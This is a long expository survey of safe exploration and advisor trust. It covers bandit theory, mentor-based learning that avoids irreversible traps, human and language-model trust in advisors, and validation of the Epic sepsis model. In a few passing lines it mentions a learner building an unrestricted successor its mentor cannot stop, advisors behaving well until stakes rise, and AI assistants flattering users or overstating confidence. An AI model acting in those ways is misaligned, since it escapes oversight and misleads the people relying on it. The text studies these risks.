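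A learner has 100 rounds and a familiar option that pays 0.5 in each. Following a new advisor pays 0.6 per round if the advisor is good, but the first test pays nothing if the advisor is bad. One test reveals which it is. Before that test, the learner has a reliable estimate, q, of the probability that the advisor is good.

If a bad test loses only one round, testing can gain 10 or lose 0.5, so it is worthwhile when 10q > 0.5(1 − q), or when q is above about 5%. If a bad test ends all reward, the possible loss is 50, and testing is worthwhile only when q is above about 83%.

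More rounds make only the first kind of test more attractive. Over 1,000 rounds, the threshold for a test that uses up one round drops to 0.5%, because the learner has longer to benefit from a good advisor. The threshold for a test that may end all reward stays at 83%, because the learner also has ten times as much to lose.

Even when q is above the threshold, a learner may do better to wait. Suppose q is 90%, and another business is already trying the same advisor and will know after ten rounds whether the advisor is good. Never testing yields 50, testing immediately yields 54 on average, and waiting for the other business's result yields 58.1 on average. A learner who can wait should test immediately only if q is above 98%. If testing a bad advisor lost the learner only one round's payoff, testing immediately would yield 58.95 on average, slightly more than waiting.

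The 4.1 that the learner gains by waiting is an *option value*. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, described it in 1974. Someone who builds a dam in a wild valley can't restore the valley later, whereas waiting a year keeps both choices open. It may therefore be better to wait even if the dam's expected benefits exceed its costs. This argument depends on information arriving in the meantime. If the learner could find out about the advisor only by following it, waiting would just postpone the same gamble.

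### Keeping a reserve

A learner can also limit its losses from testing advice. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies a company that wants to explore new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), the learner's total earnings may never fall more than a fraction α below what the familiar option would have earned.

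With α = 0.1 and a familiar option that yields 0.5, the learner must average at least 0.45. Each familiar round adds 0.05 to its reserve, and a test that yields nothing would use up 0.45, so the learner needs nine familiar rounds before its first test. Later tests need less reserve once the learner has enough evidence to rule out the worst results, and an advisor whose advice yields 0.6 adds 0.15 in every round. An advisor can also build up this reserve to waste it later, a risk whenever a learner raises the stakes gradually.

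In the experiments in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), UCB, the optimistic rule without a limit, sometimes fell below the permitted level, as did a version that checked the limit only at set intervals. The versions that checked it in every round never fell below that level, but they had somewhat higher regret.

The learner must know something beforehand about the baseline, the familiar option. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) limits the shortfall in rewards actually received, but it assumes that the baseline gives a known, constant reward. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) assumes only that the baseline's average reward is not negative, and lets the learner start with a reserve from outside. Its guarantee applies to expected rewards, so a company that meets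 it could still run out of cash through bad luck.

Lasting effects weaken this protection. As *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, returning to the familiar policy may not start rebuilding the reserve immediately. A shop that lost customers during a test will earn less than usual even after it returns to its old supplier.

A reserve is almost useless if a test can end all reward. In the 100-round example with α = 0.1, the learner must finish with at least 45, so it can't risk such a test until it has earned 45, which takes 90 rounds. By then a good advisor could add at most 1.

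### Why traps defeat the usual guarantees

A *trap* is a situation that the learner can't leave and that lowers all later rewards. Kosoy (2019) uses two possible worlds in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* to show why traps rule out the usual guarantees. In the first world, action a gives a reward of 1 per round, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the second world, the two actions are swapped. If the learner takes action a first with probability p, its expected regret over T rounds is about (1 − p)T in the first world and at least about pT in the second. Whatever rule the learner uses, its expected regret is therefore at least about T/2 in one of the two worlds.

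*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Most researchers avoid it by assuming that every mistake is recoverable or that the learner periodically returns to its starting point. Others measure regret only from the learner's current state. By that standard, a learner in Hell has zero regret, since all its remaining actions are equally bad. The record used to judge promises also leaves out later losses.

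These assumptions determine how the learner behaves. Kosoy notes that if the class of environments is broad enough, learners following rules with low regret in this forgiving sense eventually enter every trap they encounter. This behavior may be acceptable in a simulator but not in surgery.

To avoid traps, the learner needs either prior knowledge of which actions are safe or help from someone who has it, called a *mentor* in the theory. The learner assumes the mentor is safe to follow but tries to ask it as rarely as possible.

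### Asking a mentor for help

Asking the mentor once can be enough to tell Kosoy's two worlds apart. If the mentor is known never to enter traps, then seeing it take action a tells the learner, without trying b, what b does and that it is in the first world, so it can take a on its own from then on.

Kosoy's general method, *delegative reinforcement learning*, starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each describes how the world works and how the mentor behaves. The learner draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it lets the mentor act and updates its beliefs. It also removes hypotheses that have become very unlikely, so that it doesn't keep deferring to the mentor because of them.

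The mentor must avoid traps and have at least a small chance of taking the best long-run action. It can otherwise be mediocre, and the learner can end up performing much better than the mentor. If the learner cares about roughly the next 10,000 rounds, its regret is on the order of 1,000 and it asks on the order of 10 questions, ignoring large factors that depend on the list of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, the regret guarantee is uninformative unless the learner looks more than a trillion rounds ahead.

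Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, wanted a method that does not need a list of possible worlds. They also use a stricter measure of success. A learner with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe in each round does only 0.001 worse per round than a perfectly safe one, but has a 63% chance of catastrophe over 1,000 rounds. They therefore multiply the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe in each round, and define regret as the mentor's product minus the learner's. This regret must approach zero in total, not just on average.

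They first prove that this is impossible in general. Suppose each case is a number between 0 and 1, and the range consists of 30,000 short sections. Each section has its own right action, so asking about one reveals nothing about the others. A wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 60,000, and 1 in 120,000 on average. Over a million rounds, a learner who asks 1,000 questions must guess in at least 29,000 sections and will be wrong in about half of them. These small risks add up, so the learner has only about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

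Asking somewhat more often does not solve the problem, because an opponent can choose a different number of sections. For any learner who asks in a shrinking share of rounds, the worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning almost certain catastrophe, as the number of rounds grows.

The result changes if the learner knows a *policy class*, a family of rules that includes the mentor's, and the family is simple enough to learn. A finite Littlestone dimension is sufficient. A weaker condition, finite VC dimension, also works if the cases are not too concentrated on a few inputs. The learner then combines two methods:

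1. It keeps weights on the rules in the family and asks the mentor in randomly chosen rounds. Each answer tests every rule at once, as one action tests many advisors under Exp4.
2. Before acting on a rule, it looks for a similar earlier case in which the mentor took the same action. If it finds none, it asks.

The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the search for similar cases limits the harm from each one. The limit on harm assumes that an action that was safe in one case is nearly as safe in similar cases. In an example from the 2025 paper, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray probably carry about the same risk of cancer. Under these assumptions, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks approach zero.

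The 2024 paper left open whether a learner could also earn high rewards in a world with traps, and the 2025 paper proves that it can. The learner and the mentor start in the same state, but each then faces the consequences of its own actions, so a learner who enters a trap that the mentor avoids incurs regret in every later round. But if the learner's total chance of going wrong is δ, its expected loss over T rounds is at most about δT, so a small δ keeps the average loss per round small.

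The method still asks many questions when cases have many features. Over T rounds with n features, the share of rounds in which it asks one shrinks roughly as T<sup>−1/(2n+2)</sup>. After a million rounds, that is 3% for one feature, 18% for three and 53% for ten, ignoring constants. The learner must also recognise unfamiliar cases perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem. It also can't learn from near misses the way someone becomes more careful about food after having food poisoning.

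### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a different kind of learner, which avoids traps by being pessimistic about anything new. It keeps a list of *world-models*, hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions. It selects models from most to least probable until they cover a fraction β of its belief, then chooses the plan with the best worst case across those models.

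Suppose the learner gives three models probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. A new supplier would pay 0.6, 0.55 and 0 under these models, while the familiar supplier pays 0.5 under all three. With β = 0.95, the learner considers the first two models and switches to the new supplier. With β = 0.99, it considers all three and stays with the familiar one.

Such a learner would never discover much alone, so it sometimes lets a mentor act. It does this more often when it thinks the mentor might get much more reward than the learner's own worst case, and always when that worst case is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the learner eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of letting the mentor act approaches zero. The learner may do better than the mentor. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5 and the mentor chooses by tossing a coin, the learner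 ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

Pessimism can protect the learner even from disasters that nobody has described to it. For any event that has never happened, such as a first sale on credit, we can imagine a world identical to the true one except that all rewards stop after that event. Past observations can't distinguish the two worlds. If the learner's models include the imagined world, the learner will either avoid the event or leave the decision to the mentor.

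The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the initial probability of the imagined world. If w is one in a million, guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 1% requires β = 0.99999999. A learner this pessimistic would be very reluctant to try anything new. Cohen and Hutter suggest having the mentor make every decision for a long initial period, so that the learner becomes more confident about the true world and w rises.

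Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify the method. Their learner believes rewards can be as low as −L, although actual rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it believes it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the learner's expected future reward drops to −1 or below. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanently receiving −999 is enough for the mentor to take over.

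A randomly chosen mentor also takes over from time to time and stays in control for a stretch, because a single action may not show how well the mentor's approach works in the long run. The learner eventually does about as well as its best mentor in almost all rounds. The mentors' share of the decisions shrinks towards zero, but sometimes slowly. If the learner values each round at 90% of the one before, mentors still act about a fifth of the time after a million rounds under the suggested schedule.

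If L is large enough, the learner never causes a simple kind of event before a mentor has. An event is simple if a short program can recognise it, and each extra bit in that program doubles the required L. The rule blocks harmless new events as well as disasters, so if a short program can recognise a level of performance that no mentor has reached, the learner can't reach it either. The rule is also impossible to compute exactly.

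### Who vouches for the mentor?

A mentor is an advisor too, and these methods rely on assumptions about it that the learner doesn't test.

| Method | Assumption about the world | Assumption about the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | It is on a finite list of hypotheses | It never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action |
| Plaut and colleagues | Similar cases call for similar actions | It follows a fixed rule from a known, learnable family and is almost always safe |
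| Cohen and Hutter | It is among the learner's models, and rewards stay above zero | Its rule is among those the learner considers, and it never causes the disaster in question |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | A program could in principle simulate it, and rewards are never negative | No mentor ever causes the disaster in question |

In Kosoy's method, the mentor is safe under every hypothesis on the list, so no observation could convince the learner that the mentor is dangerous. Plaut and colleagues measure regret relative to the mentor, so if the mentor has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, a learner with the same chance has no regret. They say that any high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there is none, it may be better to avoid the application. Someone other than the learner must then judge whether the mentor is safe enough.

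A good record is limited evidence that a mentor's advice won't lead to catastrophe. Suppose a learner will consult a mentor 10,000 times and wants the total risk of catastrophe to stay below 1%. The risk per consultation must then be below about one in a million. Establishing this with 95% confidence from results alone would take about three million comparable cases without a catastrophe. Even that would not be enough if the mentor had something to gain by behaving well until the stakes were high.

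Cohen and Hutter's mentor has to avoid dangerous actions when it acts, but it doesn't have to recognise them, as a supervisor who vetoes actions would. An experienced pilot, for example, might never attempt a certain sequence of manoeuvres, even if they don't know that it would be fatal. This is a good reason to ask the mentor what it would do instead of asking it to approve the learner's plan.

However, the mentor's good habits may not help in a situation it would never have got into. A pilot who takes over in the middle of an unusual manoeuvre has no routine to fall back on. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that each mentor inherits the consequences of others' actions, and that researchers still need to study whether mentors can remain safe under those conditions. The learner might also have built a successor that lacks the same restrictions and that the mentor may be unable to stop.

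Adding mentors improves performance but can reduce safety. Ebtekar and Cohen's learner competes with the best of its mentors, but any one of them can cause the first disaster. If each of ten mentors independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one is. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using formal verification, a mathematical proof that a mentor's policy is safe, to admit more adventurous mentors. This might work if the mentor is a program, but not if it is a human doctor.

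None of these methods covers a mentor with interests of its own. They also don't resolve a dispute between two mentors who each believe the other's recommendation is fatal, since the learner can't follow either one without risking that the other is right.

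## How people and language models learn whom to follow

People choosing advisors in daily life don't calculate weights or keep records the way the learning rules require. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five preregistered experiments, with 1,351 online participants, that show what people do instead when they deal with the same advisors many times.

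In the first study, people with experience of a lottery task gave advice on it. They tended to recommend whichever lottery was better most of the time, even if it was worse on average. The other four studies paired this human advice with an algorithm that favoured either the lottery with the higher average payoff or the one that was usually better. New participants, who did not know the odds, chose between lotteries repeatedly. They came to prefer whichever advisor, human or algorithm, more strongly favoured the usually better lottery. This often overturned their initial preference.

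Suppose one lottery always pays 4, while another pays 5 nine times out of ten and loses 20 the rest of the time. The second beats the first in 90% of rounds but averages only 2.5, and there is a 35% chance that ten rounds pass without a loss. Exp4 would eventually give more weight to the advisor who recommends the first lottery, because a loss of 20 lowers an advisor's weight far more than a shortfall of 1 does. People seem to count how often each advisor wins instead, so an advisor who wants a following could recommend gambles that usually win a little and occasionally lose a lot.

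The preference depended on how easily participants could tell which advisor was better most of the time. That is harder for a learner who sees only the chosen lottery's payoff and so has to compare results from different rounds.

People don't always change advisors readily. Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer let participants delegate their lottery choices to an algorithm. Most were willing from the start to delegate to an algorithm that maximised the average payoff, but fewer trusted one that tried to predict what they would have chosen themselves. In later rounds, people mostly stuck to their first decision. A payoff of zero made them more likely to drop the algorithm that predicted their choices, but not the one that maximised the average payoff.

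When every advisor's results are visible, people's choices resemble a known learning rule. In *Comparing Human Predictions from Expert Advice to On-line Optimization Algorithms*, Xia, Zhu and Griffiths (2023) asked 120 people to predict on ten successive days whether a stock would rise or fall. Five experts gave advice, and a table showed how each had done on every earlier day, so participants had full feedback and didn't need to follow an expert to learn how well it did.

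The researchers compared the participants' choices with several rules. The simplest follows the majority and ignores the past. Another weights each expert by their share of correct predictions. A third, *multiplicative weights*, is closely related to Exp4's rule and cuts an expert's weight by a fixed fraction after each mistake. With a cut of 40%, an expert who has been wrong on four days out of nine keeps 13% of the weight of one who has never been wrong, compared with 56% when experts are weighted by correct predictions.

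Multiplicative weights fitted best. Its predictions clearly differed from participants' choices on one of 40 days, compared with five for the rule based on each expert's share of correct predictions and 17 for following the majority. The best-fitting cuts to an expert's weight after a wrong prediction ranged from 17% to 43%, while the theoretically recommended cut is about 40% for five experts and ten days. However, the comparison used the share of participants who chose "up" each day, and a group's choices can match a randomised rule even if each member follows a fixed one.

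### Giving up on an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than a human forecaster. These findings can both be true if people expect a lot from algorithms and lower their opinion quickly after an error.

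*Explaining Algorithm Aversion with Metacognitive Bandits* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2021) shows that even a learner with no bias against machines can abandon a good AI advisor. In the experiment, 40 students judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right, across 240 trials. After each first answer, they could ask an AI for advice. The students' first answers were right 69% of the time, and the AI was right 81% of the time.

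The students could learn about the AI only by asking it, but they did not have to follow its advice to test it. There were two possible answers, so the result showed whether the AI had been right even if the student had overruled it. Testing the AI in this experiment therefore took only time and effort. Even so, the students asked less and less, and some stopped after a few trials.

The *metacognitive bandit* is a model of a student who treats "my own judgement" and "the AI" as two options in a bandit problem. In each trial the simulated student does the following:

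1. It counts its own right and wrong answers so far, and the AI's in the trials where it asked.
2. It turns each count into a range of plausible accuracies and takes an optimistic value, the 90th percentile.
3. It subtracts 0.1 from the AI's value for the trouble of asking.
4. It asks the AI if the AI's value is still higher than its own.

If the AI's first piece of advice is wrong, the optimistic value for the AI drops to about 0.31 with Kumar and colleagues' settings, or 0.21 after the penalty for asking. The student's value for its own judgement starts at about 0.81 and never falls close to 0.21, so the student never asks again. All the simulated students started with the same beliefs, but some stopped asking almost at once while others kept asking throughout, depending on their early results. The real students varied in a similar way, although the researchers compared only the general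 pattern.

Kumar and colleagues call this behaviour quasi-optimal, which seems generous. Using the 90th percentile keeps optimism fixed, and Banihashem and colleagues showed that a learner whose optimism doesn't grow over time can give up on a good option forever. The starting belief about the AI is also extreme. It gives a chance of about 75% that the AI is right either less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, so a single mistake is nearly enough to conclude that the AI is usually wrong.

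Whether giving up was a serious mistake depends on how much effort asking took. If it took none, the AI's lead of 12 percentage points means a loss of about 29 correct answers over 240 trials. The model counts the effort of asking as 0.1 of a correct answer each time, which reduces the lead to 2 points and the loss to about five correct answers.

The students asked more often when they were unsure of their own answer. This makes sense if the AI does well on problems that people find hard, but this AI struggled with the same ones. *Metacognitive Bandits*, a shorter paper by Kumar, Patel and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that the AI was 69% accurate on harder trials and 93% on easier ones, compared with 61% and 78% for people. The AI's lead was almost twice as large on the easier trials, where students were less likely to want help.

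People also draw different conclusions from the same record depending on whose it is. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people sequences of eight successes and failures and asked whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. Participants saw the whole record without having to follow anyone. Some believed the sequences came from an AI, others from a human forecaster, and others from dice. Past successes made people more willing to count on another, and this effect was strongest for the human, weaker for the AI and weakest for the dice.

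This may be rational. If human forecasters vary more in skill than AI systems, the same record is more informative about a human. But it means an accurate AI needs a longer run of good results than an equally accurate person to gain the same trust.

### Advice to explore

People are reluctant to take advice that is meant to be informative rather than right. In *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 587 people who chose among ten boxes 70 times in each task. Each box had its own average number of points. Participants saw the points only for the box they opened, so they found out how good a recommendation was only by taking it.

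After three tasks alone, most participants did three more with an algorithm that recommended a box before every choice. The algorithm learned from the boxes the participant opened and, like UCB, added a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus was small, medium or large depending on the group, and a larger bonus meant more exploration.

| Advice in the last three tasks | Average points per choice | Switches between boxes per task |
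|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 22.3 |
| Small bonus | 60.4 | 14.6 |
| Medium bonus | 60.8 | 16.7 |
| Large bonus | 60.0 | 26.0 |

Advice raised the participants' earnings, though the gain with the large bonus could have been due to chance. In simulations, the algorithms earned 61 or 62 points when they chose alone, so participants would probably have done slightly better by always accepting their recommendations.

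The algorithms with the small and large bonuses performed equally well in those simulations, but participants' choices matched the recommendations about 1.6 times as often when the bonus was small. In the published version of the study, Danwitz, Dvorak and colleagues (2025) found that people resisted the exploratory algorithm even though its advice helped them. They suggest that people may take consistency as a sign of competence.

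Part of the difference in matches may not come from persuasion, because an algorithm with a small bonus usually recommends the box with the best results so far, which many people would have opened anyway. An exploratory advisor also has a real disadvantage with myopic learners, because they undervalue exploratory advice, which could make them less myopic.

### Agreement as evidence

A learner who never finds out whether advice was right can still compare it with its own opinion. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability a, an advisor does so with probability b, and their errors are independent. They agree with probability

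ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Someone who is right more than half the time will agree more often with a better advisor. If they are right 71% of the time, they will agree with an 80% accurate advisor on 63% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. Someone who is guessing will agree with both half the time, so they can't use agreement to learn which advisor is better.

*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, by Jaquiery and Yeung, cites a 2021 finding by Pescetelli and Yeung that people put more trust in advisors who agree with them, especially when they never see the correct answers. Jaquiery and Yeung tested whether people also choose such advisors. In nine experiments with 360 people in total, participants answered questions with the help of one computerised advisor and then another. After this practice, they could choose either advisor for each new question.

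Some participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots. Others estimated the dates of historical events. Some in this second group saw the correct answer after each practice question, so they could tell whether the advice had been right even if they had rejected it. The table shows how often participants chose the first advisor in each pair.

| Choice of advisors | Dots, answers hidden | Dates, answers hidden | Dates, answers shown |
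|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45%* | 67% |
| More agreeable over less agreeable | 61% | 63% | 52%* |
| Accurate over agreeable | 54%* | 49%* | 83% |

*Not reliably different from 50%.

People who saw the answers strongly preferred accurate advisors to advisors who agreed with them. Without answers, people could still recognise the more accurate advisor in the dots task but not in the dates task. The formula suggests that this is because agreement was a better guide to accuracy in the dots task, where people were right 71% of the time and had 60 practice questions with each advisor. Under those conditions, the more accurate advisor would have agreed with them more often in about 80% of cases. The figure is only about 50% for the dates task, where people were right 59% of the time and had 15 questions with each advisor. If they had seen the answers to those 15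 questions, the more accurate advisor would have been right more often in about 86% of cases.

An advisor's agreement stops being good evidence of accuracy when the advisor shares the learner's biases or flatters the learner. In the dots task, one advisor agreed with participants 77% of the time and the other 52%. Participants preferred the one that agreed more often, although both were right 71% of the time.

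They could in principle have noticed that an advisor agreed with them too often. By the formula, even a perfect advisor would agree with someone who is right 71% of the time on only 71% of questions, so an advisor who agrees more often than that can't be independent. Anyone who knows roughly how often they are right can therefore treat too much agreement as a warning, including agreement from an AI assistant that tends to side with its users. It would also help to check when the advisor agrees, because, as Jaquiery and Yeung point out, an honest advisor should agree more often when a well-calibrated person is confident, while a flatterer may agree just as readily with a guess.

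Many people draw no conclusions about an advisor from its advice. In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026), 307 participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of mostly green balls. The advisor was equally likely to be always right or right only half the time. Participants received one free piece of advice, made a guess, and then, before learning the ball's colour, decided whether to buy advice from the same advisor about a second ball.

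When seven of the ten balls are green, a perfect advisor says "green" 70% of the time and a defective one 50%. Hearing "green" should raise the probability that the advisor is perfect from 50% to 58%, and hearing "blue" should lower it to 38%. After "blue", more advice is not worth buying, because following it would give a 69% chance of being right, and guessing green would give 70%.

Participants were just as willing to buy after "blue" as after "green", and about half didn't change their opinion of the advisor. Many repeated their previous buying decision if their last guess had been right, even though each round brought a new advisor. They did use the advice sensibly when guessing the colour. Misjudging an advisor's quality also made little difference to their scores, because buying and following useless advice lowered a participant's expected score by only about 11 points, from 350. People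 might think harder about an advisor when more is at stake.

### Advisors who sound sure

A learner who can't see an advisor's record may judge the advisor by its confidence. In experiments by Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), confident advisors lost credibility when people saw that they had been wrong. When this information was unavailable or cost money, confident advisors were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. Their confidence also made people less interested in paying to check their accuracy. Tenney and colleagues (2019) found that overconfident people who had made explicit claims lost standing once others learned the results, while those who had only looked and acted confident did not. A record can therefore expose overconfidence only if the advisor made claims specific enough to check against the outcome.

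Mild overconfidence is hard to spot even when the learner sees every correct answer. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people worked on 30 problems with a simulated AI assistant that stated its confidence each time. They learned the right answer after every problem, whether or not they had followed the AI. One version was overconfident: its stated confidence averaged about 72%, but it was right 64% of the time.

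If each stated confidence counts as a promise, this assistant's record after 30 problems is about −2.5. A perfectly calibrated assistant would do at least that badly about one time in seven, so 30 problems are too few to distinguish this assistant from a calibrated one. An assistant that overclaimed as much as the GPT-5.2-Codex coding agents would have a record of about −11, which a calibrated assistant would almost never get by chance.

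Participants also rated their trust in the AI after each problem, and this rating affected how they treated its next recommendation. Doctors in the study who made diagnoses with a calibrated assistant accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The assistant's stated confidence already gave the chance that each recommendation was right, so the latest success or failure was no reason to treat the next one differently.

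Srinivasan and Thomason had the assistant give reasons for its recommendation when a user's trust was low, and reasons the recommendation might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced mistaken reliance and mistaken rejection by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing users to pause reduced over-reliance but did not help those who trusted the assistant too little.

The method needs users to report their trust, because the researchers could not estimate it well from behaviour alone. It also depends on the developer's goodwill, since a company that profits from its users' trust has a reason to offer only the supporting explanations.

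Telling people how accurate an advisor is can work when they have too little experience with the advisor to judge for themselves. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) used transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

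Participants who didn't know they had the worst AI expected too much of it, so they ended up with fewer correct answers than they would have had alone. Those who knew its accuracy relied on it less and avoided the loss. The best AI helped people equally whether or not they knew its accuracy, because it was about as good as they expected.

Disclosing an advisor's interests may change how people use its advice less than disclosing its accuracy does. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as persuasive when participants knew that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome. Human advisors who were paid to promote a fund had a significantly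 smaller effect. People who know only an advisor's interests have to work out for themselves how much to discount its advice, which they could judge directly from its accuracy.

In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) found a similar gap between how much people trusted advice and how much it helped them. Participants estimated how much of a news article a person had written and how much an AI had written. They gave ChatGPT's estimates more weight than those of other participants, but their own estimates improved mainly when the advice they relied on was good.

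Experts on familiar tasks can do much better than these results suggest. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied experts who answered questions with an AI as a partner. Sometimes they had to decide whether to let the AI answer without knowing what it would say. At other times they saw its answer, with a confidence level and an explanation, before deciding whether to adopt it. They missed a chance to benefit from the AI in 3.9% of cases and let it mislead them in 1.7%, and their judgement of when to rely on it improved with practice. The paper recommends that explanations cite specific clues or quotations, which someone who knows the subject can check.

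### Language models as followers

Language models also receive advice from users, documents and other models. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026, *Who Do LLMs Trust?*) tested how much the label on a source affects a model's answers. They asked Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. They stated in each prompt that up to nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. This answer was right half the time, whatever the label.

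| Questions | Wrong answers accepted from nine experts | Wrong answers accepted from nine language models | Errors without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 37% | 16% | 10–12% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39% | 16% | 4–11% |
| Moral judgement | 64% | 39% | 13–38% |

Friends had about as much influence as other language models. When one expert disagreed with one language model, the four models rarely changed their original answer, but 81% to 95% of the changes were towards the expert's answer. When a friend replaced the expert, most changes were towards the language model's answer.

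The researchers also measured how far advice shifted Llama's probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the reading task. Nine experts who were wrong typically multiplied the odds of their answer by about 2,900, nine language models by about 40, and nine friends by about 10. By Bayes' rule, these factors are right if the advisors are independent and each expert is correct 71% of the time, each language model 60% and each friend 56%. Llama's deference to experts would therefore be modest if they really were experts and had formed their opinions separately.

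Neither condition is easy to verify from a prompt. A bad advisor can call itself an expert and can just as easily claim that eight colleagues agree with it. A learner that accepts these claims gives a false credential the same weight as a long record of good advice.

The experiment measured the models' initial trust, since they received no results that could have shown them the experts were right only half the time. People in the lottery studies often reversed their initial preference between human and machine after seeing how each advisor's recommendations turned out. A language model can do the same only if it has access to earlier results, through its prompt, a stored memory or further training. A developer can instead use ordinary software to store each advisor's promises and outcomes and apply one of the learning rules, with the advisor's credentials affecting only its starting weight.

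## Testing AI advice in medicine

A hospital's software already stores an AI system's predictions and what happened to each patient, but these records are hard to use for judging the system because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a system warns that 100 patients are at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat all 100 early, and 10 develop sepsis. The warnings prevented 20 cases if 30 patients would have developed sepsis without treatment, but none if only the same 10 would have. The hospital's records look the same either way, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment.

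In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, a doctor who performed a biopsy found out whether the machine was right. Acting on a sepsis warning can remove that evidence, because treatment may prevent the sepsis the warning predicted. The more a warning helps doctors prevent sepsis, the more it looks like a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls such treatment a *confounding medical intervention*.

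### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical records software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an *AUC* (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

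Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics.

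The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic's figure measured performance on an easier task than the one hospitals needed help with, which was spotting sepsis before doctors did.

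In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters by calculating one model's AUC in three ways on 77,582 hospital stays.

| Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions until the patient left hospital | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before doctors had also begun testing or treating for it | 0.47 |

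The model's predictions seem to have reflected the suspicions behind the doctors' orders. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations, using different workflows, had published evidence that the model helped patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. The new version's AUC stayed at 0.80 or above when they counted only predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis. Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were realistic this time. False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, staff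 would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours.

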